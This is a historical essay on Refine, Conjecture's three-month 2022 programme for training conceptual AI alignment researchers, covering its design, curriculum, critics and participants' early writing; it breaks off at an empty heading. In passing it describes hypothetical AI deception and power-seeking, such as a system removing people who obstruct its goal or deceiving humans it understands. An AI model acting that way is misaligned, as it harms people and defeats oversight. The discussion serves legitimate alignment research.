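# Refine: Conjecture's 2022 Incubator for Conceptual Alignment Researchers

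## What Refine was and the field it entered

Refine was a three-month paid programme for people who wanted to become independent researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Adam Shimi, a computer scientist, ran it from August to October 2022 at Conjecture, a London start-up. He took five participants and wanted each to leave with an approach to alignment that nobody else was pursuing. In a November 2022 post-mortem, he scored the programme 0 out of 5 on that target, and Conjecture ran no second cohort.

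### Conceptual and applied research

Refine served only one part of the field, conceptual alignment research. Researchers in this area study what the alignment problem is and what a solution would look like, mainly through argument, definition and mathematics rather than experiments on current models.

One conceptual question in the research directions Conjecture published at its founding is how to describe a large language model such as GPT, which learns to predict the next piece of a text (Conjecture, 2022). It could be described as an agent that picks its words to achieve goals. Conjecture's researchers proposed describing it as a simulator instead. On this view, the model continues a text in the manner of whatever process might have produced it, and any goals that show up in the output belong to the characters it is simulating. The choice affects what a safety researcher should worry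 about. If the model is an agent, the researcher needs to find out what goals training has given it. If it is a simulator, more depends on which character a prompt calls up, and the same model may play a well-meaning character for one user and a malicious one for the next. Running the model does not settle the question by itself, since both descriptions fit a good deal of what it does. Much of the work is stating the two descriptions precisely enough to show where their consequences differ.

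Experimental work on current models is different. For example, the same list included a plan to locate and edit factual knowledge inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT. In such a project, a researcher alters the part of the network that seems to hold a fact, then asks the model about the fact again to see whether its answer changes. Other people can repeat the test.

Shimi had drawn this line a year before Refine, in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021). He counted as conceptual both "deconfusion", which means getting clear about ideas such as deception or power-seeking, and the search for solutions to the problems this exposes. He counted as applied the work of testing those ideas by experiment and adapting existing fields such as deep learning to alignment. He thought the field needed both, because conceptual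 work alone would give people a good abstract idea of what to do but no way to do it in time, and applied work alone would let them build and study models without knowing what to be careful of.

Two readers questioned Shimi's boundary between conceptual and applied research. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which for years made up most of the alignment field, asked where to put software experiments that test ideas far outside current machine learning. Shimi replied that the experiments were applied and the thinking behind them conceptual, because he was classifying pieces of research, not researchers. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, suggested that the real difference was whether an author talks openly about superintelligent systems or mainly about existing algorithms. Shimi agreed that the two clusters looked like that, but held that the difference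 in methods also mattered. The boundary is rough, but Shimi had a practical reason for wanting one.

Shimi's reason was that applied research had far outgrown conceptual research, which he attributed to incentives. Applied work sits inside machine learning, yields experiments, and uses skills that universities teach. Machine-learning conferences almost never accepted conceptual papers. Part of his evidence came from Ryan Carey, who was arguing the other way. Carey had pointed out that alignment papers were getting into major venues at a growing rate, about ten in the previous year, but had named "Logical Inductors" and "AI safety via debate" as very hard to publish. Shimi noted that both were conceptual. By his account, new conceptual researchers were the few people who had struggled long enough with the Alignment Forum, the website where most such work appears, to get an idea of what was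 going on. Without conferences and referees, there is also no ready outside measure of the quality of a newcomer's conceptual work, so anyone who runs a training programme for it has to decide what counts as success.

### Conjecture and Adam Shimi

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture and announced it on 8 April 2022. Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, an online collective that trained and released open language models. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) dates the company's formation to March 2022, with three founders and five early employees. Conjecture was therefore about a month old when Shimi began recruiting for Refine.

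Venture capital funded Conjecture, with roughly $10 million raised in 2022. The investors included Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. The founders kept complete control. They chose to run a for-profit company that sold products because they thought this would let them raise money quickly and still leave them free to expand alignment research. They expected the first artificial general intelligence to arrive soon and come from existing machine-learning methods, so they focused most of their own research on such systems. Refine's participants did not have to share this outlook, work on Conjecture's research, or collaborate with the company afterwards.

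Shimi had been an independent researcher before he joined. He finished a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing at IRIT, a French computer science institute, in 2020, and from the middle of that year he worked on alignment with Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports much early-career work on AI risk, then gave him $60,000 for a year of independent research, according to its report *May 2021* (2021). He studied the conceptual question of what it means for a system to be goal-directed, and whether the notion has a mathematical definition. Adam Gleave, who evaluated the application, doubted that Shimi or anyone else would find a definition that everybody accepted, but thought the attempt would expose hidden assumptions. Gleave also wrote that he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research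 because it is hard to be productive in isolation. Shimi's doctorate and around an hour a week of informal mentorship from Hubinger helped his case.

Shimi had entered alignment with a grant, a topic of his own and about an hour a week of someone else's attention, a route close to the one Refine tried to improve. At Conjecture he led the epistemology team, which studied how alignment research makes progress and what its researchers could learn from the history and philosophy of science. According to the founding announcement, he would also run a planned structure for hosting independent conceptual researchers with outside funding. That plan included an incubator for new researchers from the start.

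### What a newcomer could join in 2022

Demand for a way into the field was rising. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund went from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022, according to the fund's payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Caleb Parikh, one of the fund's managers, recalled in the same report that junior researchers had had very few chances to try alignment research before the first of the larger mentoring programmes began. Many of those chances were informal, and people found them by writing to strangers or meeting researchers at conferences.

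By the time Refine opened, four programmes stood out. SERI MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, paired each scholar with an established alignment researcher for a summer in Berkeley. It was already the best funded of the four. The Long-Term Future Fund gave it $316,000 in June 2022, and Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records grants of $1,008,127 for its second cohort. It continues as MATS Research, a nonprofit that has supported 446 researchers, according to its co-lead, Ryan Kidd.

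AI Safety Camp let selected applicants test their fit for AI safety research, online or in person. PIBBSS, now Principles of Intelligence, paid researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics to spend three months on a project with a mentor from AI safety. It held its first fellowship in 2022 and had supported around 50 people by the time it recruited for 2025, according to *Apply to the 2025 PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship*. AGI Safety Fundamentals was a course that taught the field's basic arguments and literature, using a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo. SERI MATS described its ideal applicant as someone with an understanding of the field equivalent to what the course taught.

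Shimi liked these programmes but thought none of them was designed to produce conceptual researchers, each with their own agenda, a connected set of questions and methods to pursue for years.

### The course of events

Shimi opened applications for the incubator on 15 April 2022, a week after Conjecture had said they would open in about a month. He asked for people who wanted to find and pursue new "research bets", his term for ideas promising enough to try for a few months before deciding whether to continue. He planned a first cohort of four or five and expected more cohorts to follow. The incubator offered about $3,000 a month after tax, travel to and from London, housing for the whole period, a desk in Conjecture's office, and help with grant applications at the end. The selection process included a work task.

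On 20 July Shimi explained the reasoning behind the programme in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) and named the participants: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia, and Shimi remarked that none was British or American. He described two as already deeply involved in the alignment field, two as having thought about the problem a lot on their own, and one as relatively new to it.

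The cohort met from August to October, first in France for administrative reasons and then at Conjecture's offices in London. Participants published regularly from early on, including on LessWrong, a discussion site that shares many of its posts with the Alignment Forum. The dated list of posts on LessWrong's *Refine* page shows a first "blog post day" on 13 August, a second a week later, and a third in mid-September that lasted a week.

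Conjecture publicly reviewed its first eight months on 23 November and judged Refine better at bringing people into the field than at producing research. On 24 November it published Shimi's post-mortem, *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), in which he announced that he planned no new cohort in the foreseeable future.

The programme's cost is less clear. Shimi named the Long-Term Future Fund as the funder in July but gave no figure. On the advertised terms, stipends for five people over three months come to about $45,000, not counting tax, housing, travel or Shimi's own time. The payout report by Bergal and colleagues lists $234,121 in March 2022 to Jessica Cooper for the trial of a new London organisation meant to multiply the number of AI safety researchers by ten. Shimi wrote that the idea for Refine came partly from a project for an independent lab with Cooper, so this grant may have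 funded Refine. That is a guess, since the entry doesn't mention Refine or Conjecture.

### The question and the evidence

Refine was a bet that suitable people, with the right support, could begin to produce original conceptual research within three months. This matters to anyone who wants more such researchers soon, because the alternatives are to wait years for people to mature or to search harder for the few who need little training. Refine missed its target, but how much one short programme shows about whether this is possible remains an open question.

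The direct evidence is a single cohort of five people, with no comparison group. Shimi chose them through an application process, not at random, and his post-mortem covers only the people who took part, so what difference the programme made is almost entirely a matter of judgement. Four of the five had thought seriously about alignment before they arrived, and might have written some of that autumn's work anyway. But a participant who left without an original agenda might have found one with six more months of the same support. The cohort is also too small to distinguish a bad programme from bad luck. If one participant in five would normally succeed at something this hard, a cohort of five would produce no successes about a third of the time.

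## How the programme was meant to produce original researchers

Shimi built Refine on an argument about how scientists solve hard problems. He began publishing parts of it in April 2022, in essays that the participants would later study, and set it out in full on Conjecture's website in July, shortly before the cohort met.

### The argument for variety

Shimi wrote in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022) that he would not bet on any existing alignment proposal, and he thought the field might have only 5 to 15 years to find a better one. He still wanted people to keep working on those proposals, because he thought several captured part of the problem.

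He then argued from the history of science that scientists rarely reach a hard discovery in one step, and more often assemble it from ideas that were each partly wrong. When Copernicus put the sun at the centre, his system at first predicted the planets' positions less well than Ptolemy's. Chemists worked out the formulas of basic molecules by combining several approaches, each of them incomplete. Einstein drew on many unconvincing attempts to unify mechanics and electromagnetism.

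Shimi wanted alignment researchers who differed from one another, as well as more of them. Researchers sometimes asked each other which colleague they would most like to have ten copies of, which Shimi thought missed the point. Each researcher is good at drawing out certain kinds of evidence, and the returns from any one angle diminish, so the tenth copy would mostly find what the first nine had found. He pointed out that Henri Poincaré was a better mathematician than Einstein and had worked on the same problem, but Einstein was better at seeing what existing physics already implied.

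Shimi also expected alignment to be harder than most scientific problems, for reasons he taught in the first week. He concluded that the field needed many more people trying more varied approaches. He focused on conceptual researchers because he thought most new angles came from them.

The argument depends mostly on its historical step, which is open to two objections. First, Shimi chose his cases from successes. Historians remember the partly wrong ideas that led somewhere, and nobody has counted those that led nowhere, although Shimi did say that most odd ideas would turn out to be garbage. Second, progress in these cases was slow. Copernicus published in 1543, and the sun-centred system became clearly more accurate only with Kepler's ellipses in 1609. Shimi accepted that science had usually taken far longer than the field had time for, and saw this as a reason to find ways to speed it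 up.

A more important problem for Refine is that Copernicus and Einstein knew their subjects thoroughly before they broke with accepted views. Their careers are evidence that a field gains from different views, but not that newcomers can supply those views, let alone within three months.

### Three obstacles

Shimi blamed the shortage of varied researchers partly on mentoring. Nearly every route into conceptual work relied on established conceptual researchers as mentors, and he thought newcomers absorbed their "ontological commitments", or assumptions about what the problem consists of. For example, a newcomer whose first mentor studies the goals that training gives a neural network may come to judge every later idea by its bearing on those goals. An idea about competition between AI companies would then seem off topic.

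He judged the other programmes by this standard. SERI MATS followed what he called the accelerated PhD model, in which newcomers work on a mentor's established agenda. The latest AI Safety Camp, which he had helped with, had moved towards the same model, and its earlier editions had lacked detailed feedback. He thought Richard Ngo's view of the problem strongly shaped AGI Safety Fundamentals. PIBBSS aimed for variety, though not necessarily for new approaches to alignment. SERI MATS differed less from Refine at the start. A member of its 2021–22 pilot, commenting on Conjecture's published post-mortem, remembered a more open-ended programme that put more weight on diversity than later cohorts did.

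Refine was meant to rely on generalist mentors, who would question and improve participants' own ideas instead of supervising work on the mentors' agendas. Shimi wanted mentors who could find value and faults in almost any approach and who understood the problem well enough to keep the work relevant. Using such mentors would also spare the scarce time of the few established researchers. He thought people who studied the history and philosophy of science, as his own team did, would suit the job. Shimi was the first cohort's only generalist mentor.

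A second obstacle, Shimi found, was that both applicants and the people running programmes held mistaken beliefs about entry requirements. Many thought a newcomer had to know all the alignment literature. He replied that the field was broader than it was deep, so a few key ideas mattered more. Others thought the work required mastery of mathematics and philosophy, but much good conceptual work used only the basics of either. Newcomers also did not need a background in machine learning, since they could pick up the relevant parts. The programme addressed these beliefs by ranking knowledge of alignment last among its selection criteria and by keeping the teaching short.

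Newcomers working alone also got almost no feedback. Even established researchers got little on the Alignment Forum, so people mostly learned what was wrong with an idea by asking colleagues, which beginners usually didn't have. Without feedback, it is hard to stay motivated or to know whether the work is still relevant to the problem. Refine spent ten of its roughly twelve weeks discussing participants' ideas and having participants improve them.

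### An incubator for research

Shimi modelled Refine on start-up incubators such as Y Combinator, which gives new companies money and about three months of advice. Founders work on their own ideas, which they bring with them or find during the programme, and Y Combinator introduces them to investors at the end. Refine likewise let participants choose their own questions, and Shimi promised them help with grant applications or jobs at the end.

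Shimi also took his main selection criterion from Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator. He wanted applicants who were "relentlessly resourceful", Graham's phrase for founders who keep looking for another way when one fails. Graham argues that persistence alone is not enough, because founders do not know in advance how hard an obstacle will be to get through. Shimi's second criterion was access to unusual ideas and ways of seeing a problem. He ranked understanding of alignment third, because he assumed that anyone who cared enough to apply had the minimum.

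In his April call for applicants he had written that prior knowledge of alignment gives people a faster start but can also narrow their sense of which ideas are worth having. He illustrated the value of outside sources with a story about a juggler who took his moves from a ballet, a flock of geese and a paper punch machine. Other jugglers could copy his moves but not his inspiration.

Refine differed from Y Combinator in the feedback its participants could get. A start-up can show customers a rough product and learn within weeks whether they want it, but nobody can test a definition of deception or a theory of human values that way. Refine's participants had to rely on their mentor's judgement instead, so much depended on how good that judgement was and what it was based on.

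### Two weeks of study

The April call set aside the first month for discussing what the alignment problem is and the assumptions behind the main approaches. By July, Shimi had cut this to two weeks and lengthened the period for generating ideas from about two months to ten weeks. This gave participants more attempts but less time to learn why earlier ones had failed.

Before the programme started, participants read five posts with conflicting views on alignment, by Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center; Andrew Critch, who studied failures involving many AI systems and institutions at once; Evan Hubinger; Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and John Wentworth, an independent researcher. The first week covered the history and philosophy of science, and the second covered how alignment researchers can know anything about their problem. Shimi wanted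 this to steer people towards the core questions while leaving them plenty of room. According to *Refine's First Blog Post Day* (2022), his report on the first week, participants read about, discussed and did exercises on "shapes of mind", productive mistakes, epistemological vigilance, and mosaics and palimpsests.

A productive mistake is a proposal that fails as a solution but shows something useful about the problem. Shimi took the idea from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making "many mistakes, mostly in the right direction". Shimura and Taniyama formulated the conjecture through which Andrew Wiles later proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Shimi paired this idea with Graham's question about unimpressive start-ups: "What Microsoft is this the Altair Basic of?" Altair Basic, a programming language for a hobbyists' computer, was Microsoft's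 first product. A critic who asks this question has to work out what a weak idea could grow into before dismissing it.

Shimi applied this to the Alignment Research Center's problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", which is how to get an AI to report what it knows. He disagreed with how the problem was set up and with every solution proposed by then. He still valued the problem because people who tried to solve it, or to explain why nobody could, had to say clearly what they thought the real difficulty was.

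**Epistemological vigilance** is the habit of stating and questioning the assumptions behind a method. The term goes back to the French philosopher Gaston Bachelard, and Pierre Bourdieu and two co-authors applied it to sociology. Shimi argued in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022) that alignment undermines six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually rely on. One or two of these fail in other fields, but he thought alignment was unusual in that all six fail.

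| Assumption | What researchers usually rely on | Why Shimi doubted it for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | Forces stay within known limits, as they do for a bridge. | Nobody knows how much power to change the world future AI systems will have. |
| Direct access | Researchers can experiment on the thing itself. | The systems that worried him did not exist in 2022. |
| Iteration | Engineers can fail, learn and try again, as they did throughout the Apollo programme. | One failure with a powerful enough system could be a catastrophe. |
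| Relaxed ergodicity | The range of things a system could do now is a good guide to its future. | A powerful system makes improbable outcomes probable. |
| Closedness | Researchers can study a phenomenon apart from its surroundings. | A powerful system could exploit whatever the researchers left out, as attackers can exploit a processor's power consumption. |
| Newtonian reaction | A push has a predictable effect. | Some systems adapt around an intervention, as a cancer can when a drug blocks one signalling pathway. |

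The doubts reinforce each other. Researchers cannot yet examine powerful systems directly, but if the first serious failure could be the last, waiting until those systems exist is dangerous, so they have to start work beforehand. Shimi did not require anyone to accept the six doubts, but he objected to people who had never considered them. For newcomers, the list served as questions to ask about any proposal, including their own.

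**Mosaics and palimpsests.** The economist David Galenson divided artists into those who plan a work fully and do their best work early, such as Picasso, and those who work by trial and error and do their best work late, such as Cézanne. Shimi's *Mosaic and Palimpsests* (2022) applied a similar division to research. In a mosaic, each new work fits into a structure that the author had from the start. Shimi's example was the long series of essays in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, set out his world view. In a palimpsest, named after a manuscript that a later scribe has written over, each work revises the one before. Christiano's blog posts, for example, keep returning to the same few topics and correcting earlier versions.

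Shimi thought readers favoured mosaics because they look finished. This preference hurts newcomers in particular, since hardly any new idea starts with a clean structure, and readers who expect one will criticise a rough draft harshly. He had made the same mistake in his own work, trying to complete large, well-structured projects when his most useful ideas had come from repeated revision.

Refine's method of repeated drafts and corrections suits palimpsests, but in Galenson's data people who work that way mature late. Shimi listed as an open problem how such researchers could improve quickly if powerful AI was only years away.

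**Unbounded Atomic Optimization** was Shimi's attempt to state the alignment problem without assuming any particular kind of AI. Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022) defines optimisation as pushing the world into a target set of states. Optimisation is unbounded if it has no known limit, and atomic if nobody can interrupt it in practice. "Atomic" comes from distributed computing, the field of Shimi's doctorate, where an atomic operation appears to other processes as either not yet begun or already finished.

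One of his examples is an instruction to make 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, about twice current output. A system could do that harmlessly. But suppose it must also be nearly certain of reaching the target and staying there. The more power it has, the more it can use to remove anything that might interfere with production, eventually including people. The reasoning does not depend on how the system works. It could be a single program that improves itself too fast for anyone to react, or a whole economy of AI systems that nobody can switch off because governments and companies cannot agree to.

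Shimi wanted the abstraction to generate new approaches. A researcher who fills in its details with neural networks trained as they are today arrives at Christiano's version of the problem. Algorithms copied from the human brain lead to Steven Byrnes's version, and economic competition leads to Critch's. A newcomer could look for an assumption that nobody had used yet and work out the version of the problem that followed from it.

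This part of the course is in some tension with the aim of minimising inherited assumptions. A person who learns to see alignment as the control of unlimited, unstoppable optimisation has taken on a mentor's assumption, even if it is more general than most. Someone who expects AI systems to remain interruptible would start from a different view of the problem. Shimi considered the abstraction itself a productive mistake, and he had the cohort read five conflicting accounts of the problem alongside it. But all five participants learned it from Shimi, who had invented it and then judged their ideas.

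### Ten weeks of ideas

After the fortnight of study, each participant repeatedly came up with an idea, explored it, and discussed it with Shimi. The discussion covered the idea's assumptions, its limits, and what was interesting about it even if it failed. If the idea stayed open, the participant followed up the directions the discussion had suggested. If it was closed, the participant wrote it up and started on something new. Shimi gave four grounds for closing an idea: there was no clear way to improve it, there was no clear way to extend it, it was not relevant, or it was relevant but not a priority.

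In an invented example, a participant with legal training proposes that an AI system should behave like a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. Trust law appeals because it handles cases where the owner cannot say in advance exactly what they want. In discussion, they find that the proposal depends mainly on a court being able to inspect the trustee's accounts and dismiss a bad trustee. Nobody may be able to dismiss a powerful AI system, so the proposal fails as it stands. But one part of trust law still looks interesting. It stops trustees from buying the trust's property for themselves, even at a fair price, which removes some temptations beforehand instead of punishing abuses later. Instead of discarding the idea, Shimi and the participant narrow it to rules of that kind.

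A week or two later the participant returns with a list of situations that an AI system should never be in. The new difficulty is that lawmakers can list a trustee's temptations because they know what people want, but nobody can yet tell what an AI system wants. Neither of them sees a way round this, so they drop the idea. The participant writes a post explaining that trust law relies on an enforcer stronger than the trustee and on knowledge of the trustee's motives, and begins again. At one or two weeks a round, ten weeks would allow five to ten rounds.

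The example also shows how much depended on the mentor. The proposal failed at the first discussion because the mentor and the participant both assumed that nobody could dismiss the system, an assumption that is the "atomic" part of Shimi's own abstraction. A mentor who expected courts and regulators to keep control would have sent the participant to study enforcement. Even a generalist mentor with no agenda to impose has views about which objections are enough to reject a proposal.

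In mid-September Shimi was still asking mainly for new ideas and cared less about whether outsiders could follow them. He planned to focus on clear writing in October, according to *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* (2022). By then one participant was trying out a role supporting other people's research.

Shimi worried that constant assessment would discourage people whose work might produce no results for a long time. He decided to judge participants when he selected them and in the post-mortem, and to concentrate on helping them in between. Closing an idea was a judgement of the idea rather than the participant, and because a write-up followed, it still counted as work done.

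The programme was to end with a final write-up and an outside review. Byrnes, Hubinger, Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Ramana Kumar each agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and judge whether it excited them. Their approaches differed widely, which reduced the risk that a single school would set the standard. But Shimi wanted ideas unlike anything the established researchers were doing, and such an idea might well have excited none of the reviewers.

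### The opposing argument

While Refine was running, one of its reviewers, John Wentworth, argued against expecting newcomers left to themselves to think differently. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), he was answering people who wanted to fund almost anyone willing to try alignment research, not writing about Refine. Their model was venture capital, where an investor makes many unrelated bets and profits from the few that succeed. Wentworth replied that the bets are related. He guessed that about 75 per cent of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help with alignment. People with a taste for theory tend to reinvent methods by which a machine infers what people want from their behaviour, as Wentworth himself had.

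If each member of a cohort of five has an independent one-in-five chance of success, there is about a one-in-three chance that none succeeds. If all five pursue the same idea and it works or fails for everyone together, that chance rises to 80 per cent. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, so the argument for variety depends on the bets being independent.

Wentworth thought most newcomers needed about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work, but that training could shorten this. He was mentoring about a dozen people at SERI MATS that summer, and guessed that SERI MATS had saved the median participant about three years. He called these impressions subjective and tentative, and he had no comparison group.

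Wentworth directed participants less than a mentor usually does. *MATS Models* (2022) describes groups of three, made up of a theorist, an experimentalist, and a third person who drew out the others' ideas and wrote them up. The third person asked for examples and repeated ideas back but was not supposed to steer, because it is easy to accidentally replace someone's vague idea with your own. In one exercise, the "game tree of alignment", a group lists strategies, works out how each would fail, proposes repairs, and works out how those would fail too. When the tree becomes unmanageable, the group looks for obstacles that keep recurring. Wentworth gave little direct feedback on participants' ideas because he did not want them to defer to him.

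Shimi and Wentworth both feared that newcomers would copy their mentors. Wentworth also expected people to mature more slowly in organisations devoted to one agenda, and named Conjecture as a place with enough variety to help. They disagreed about why newcomers thought alike. Shimi blamed mentors and wanted to protect unusual ideas from them. Wentworth thought newcomers were alike before they met any mentor, so they first had to learn to find the flaws in the obvious ideas. Shimi partly came to agree in November, when he wished that Refine had started with more of that exercise.

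Several readers doubted Wentworth's verdict on the "bad" ideas. Hubinger, commenting under Wentworth's post, thought that training AI to help with alignment was a reasonable direction, but that such suggestions were whole research topics and not yet ideas. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, thought the field dismissed ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. Radford Neal pointed out that an experienced person's objection may be mistaken, and that a newcomer will find it harder to challenge in conversation than in writing. Wentworth replied to Pope that nobody can prove an idea fails in such a young field, so most people should drop the unlikely ideas and leave one or two colleagues to examine them more closely.

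Later work has favoured Hubinger's description. In 2026 Anthropic had AI systems devise training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Public benchmarks can measure these failures, so the result does not settle Wentworth's worry about failures that nobody knows to test for. An idea that is common among beginners can still be good, but the correlation was a problem for Refine either way, because a cohort that converged on a promising approach would not have diversified the field.

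The two accounts lead to different expectations for a programme like Refine. If Shimi was right, people chosen for resourcefulness and unusual ideas should think very differently from one another at the start, and a mentor without an agenda should help them keep those differences, so that some leave after three months with approaches that nobody else is pursuing. Knowing little about alignment beforehand should not hold them back much.

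If Wentworth was right, complete beginners would probably start with similar ideas and spend most of the three months learning why the obvious ones fail. Even with training as effective as he believed his own to be, a typical beginner would still be about two years away from useful work. People who had already spent years thinking about alignment or a related subject would probably do best. Four of Refine's five participants had some background of this kind.

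Both men would have expected participants to abandon many ideas, and Wentworth recommended counting these changes of direction as a sign of progress. A long list of abandoned ideas therefore could not show whose view was right. The proposals participants made in their first days, before receiving any feedback, would have been more informative, especially if compared with the first proposals of rejected applicants.

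## What the five participants wrote during the programme

Refine's participants began publishing after one week, so their posts show how their ideas developed as well as the ideas they ended with. Shimi counted about 25 posts, of which 22 are easy to trace. LessWrong's Refine page lists 19 of these, omitting two by Tamsin Leake and one by Paul Bricman. Bricman wrote nine of the 22 and Chin Ze Shen wrote seven, together nearly three-quarters of the total. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote three, Leake two and Linda Linsefors one.

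The posts reliably show who was writing and how an idea changed from one version to the next. It can take years to find out whether an alignment proposal is useful, so the posts are poor evidence of lasting value. They also leave out office discussions that the participants never wrote up, which makes anyone who thinks mainly in conversation look less productive.

### Three deadlines

On each of the three blog post days, everyone was to try to publish something. Shimi held the first on 12 August, before the participants had started their own research, and all five wrote a post. Gietelink Oldenziel's was a list of posts he would never write. The link to it at first led to a missing page, and when a reader of *Refine’s First Blog Post Day* asked about this, Shimi explained that Gietelink Oldenziel had turned the post back into a draft by mistake.

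The second day, 19 August, followed the first week of research. LessWrong lists posts from that day by only two participants, Bricman and Chin. Shimi was still pleased, because the others had done interesting research or reading while trying to write.

For the third blog post day, Shimi announced on a Monday that posts were due that Friday, 16 September, and the participants used the whole week. He mainly wanted to push them to seek feedback, according to *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week*. Leake, Chin, Bricman and Gietelink Oldenziel all published posts, so the participant who did not write and was trying out a research support role must have been Linsefors.

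The posts from 12 August are the closest we have to the participants' untutored first ideas, which could help to decide between Shimi and Wentworth. They are not a clean sample, since the participants had already spent a week with Shimi and some had commented on each other's drafts. Still, the posts differ a great deal, more than Wentworth's argument would suggest. Linsefors described how a person's values might reach an AI's actions, Leake proposed an AI whose only goal is to run a program, Chin explained a misunderstanding, Bricman wrote about analogy, and Gietelink Oldenziel covered subjects from stock markets to the foundations of mathematics. But only Leake's post set out a way to align an AI system, and one reader recognised the idea as an old one.

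### Accounts of the problem

Linsefors's *How I think about alignment* (2022) describes what a solution would have to achieve. In her account, a person's values are physically encoded in their brain. If researchers solve alignment, a causal chain will connect this encoding to the actions of a future superintelligent AI, so that the AI acts as it does because people want it to. She called whatever travels along this chain "magic agentic fluid", using "magic" to flag that she did not yet know how it worked. She later added that "influence" meant more or less the same thing.

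A causal connection to people's values is not enough, because a deceptive AI also responds to those values. It has to know what people want in order to fool them, but it does not act on their behalf. Linsefors therefore looked for where the influence could weaken or become distorted. She divided the chain into four parts: from the brain to a person's visible behaviour, across the interaction between person and AI, through the AI's internal workings, and out into the world. She chose to study the brain, which confused her most, partly because she thought it would also show what human values are.

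In her small example, someone who wants an apple tries one thing after another until they get one. This leaves out how the wish led to that plan rather than, say, crying until a parent brings an apple. It also leaves out how people choose what to try, since anyone who tried actions at random would die before getting the apple.

Linsefors also considered an AI that amplifies a person's actions without learning their values. Power steering similarly multiplies the force of a driver's arms, and the driver notices the result at once and corrects it. Linsefors did not know how to build an equivalent for actions whose results appear much later.

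Linsefors's post belongs to value learning, the study of how an AI could find out what people want. It states the question clearly but offers no method, and commenters challenged its starting point. One argued that much of the content of human values may lie outside the brain, in a civilisation's culture. The commenter compared this to a brain that holds only the name of a hard drive on which the values are recorded, so that someone who examined the brain alone would never recover them. Linsefors replied that the information in her brain includes pointers to things in the world, and that she had never meant people care only about their own brain states. The commenter answered that what values are about is a separate question from where a researcher has to look to learn them. If the commenter was right, the chain starts before the part she had decided to study.

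Chin came to Refine from engineering in the oil and gas industry, and admitted on the first blog post day to having missed the main point of the alignment problem for a year or two. Chin had read the standard books, taken the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, and accepted that a powerful AI would probably pursue the wrong goals. But Chin did not see why this would kill everyone, when that outcome was only one of the countless things such a system could bring about.

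Chin blamed this partly on professional habit. Safety engineers in oil and gas list the specific ways a process can fail, estimate how likely each one is, and add protections. Chin had looked for equally specific failures in AI and found none of the usual stories convincing. It helped to picture a superintelligent AI as a person with immense power and a goal, who removes whatever gets in the way, rather than as a powerful tool. Chin knew the common advice against thinking of AI systems as people, but needed this picture to grasp that such a system would try very hard to achieve its goal.

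The post ended with the hope that a superintelligent AI with concepts and values like ours would care enough not to destroy us. One commenter thought this hope misplaced because any stand-in for human values leads to catastrophe if a system maximises it. The commenter argued that researchers should build systems that optimise only mildly and stay within situations where the stand-in is reliable. Another commenter replied that an AI could treat people's values as a fact about the world that it is unsure of, and so correct mistakes in its first estimate. A reader who expected many AI systems to compete thought the ones that put gaining resources first would outgrow the ones that valued people. Chin had reached a clearer view of the problem, but more experienced readers already disagreed about that view.

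Gietelink Oldenziel's *All the posts I will never write* (2022) contains more than twenty sketches, most of them a paragraph or less. Some apply the programme's teaching directly. For example, one proposes a formal definition of Shimi's "productive mistake", based on a measure of how much a new observation changes a person's beliefs.

The sketch closest to alignment is about "conceptual splintering". Two mathematical definitions can pick out the same objects under one set of assumptions but different objects under weaker assumptions. Similarly, before egg donation, the woman who gave birth to a child was always the woman whose egg it came from, but now they can be two people. An AI trained on cases where two definitions agree may follow the wrong one in cases where they differ. Gietelink Oldenziel linked his sketch to the work of Stuart Armstrong, who had argued that a related kind of splintering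 is the central problem in alignment.

In another sketch, Gietelink Oldenziel tried to explain why abilities sometimes appear suddenly. If a process has *n* steps and each one fails with probability *e*, the process succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With 100 steps, it succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time when one step in 20 fails, about 37 per cent of the time when one in 100 fails, and about 90 per cent of the time when one in 1,000 fails. A steady improvement at each step therefore produces a jump in the result. The formula assumes that a single error ruins everything, so the jump should be gentler where people or machines can notice and repair mistakes. Gietelink Oldenziel saw the same pattern in cultural transmission, economic development and the origin of life. He repeated the idea in a set of short notes in October, still only as a brief summary.

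The comments dealt with his side remarks more than with alignment. He had promised a survey of how Aumann's agreement theorem can fail. The theorem states that rational people who share the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly continue to disagree. One reader objected that it usually works well, and gave the example of his girlfriend asking him what there is for dinner and believing his answer. In a sketch on the thermodynamics of life, he claimed that all organisms rot. A reader answered that the cells that produce eggs and sperm do not. Another reply was that they do, but that reproduction and selection outpace the damage.

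### New proposals

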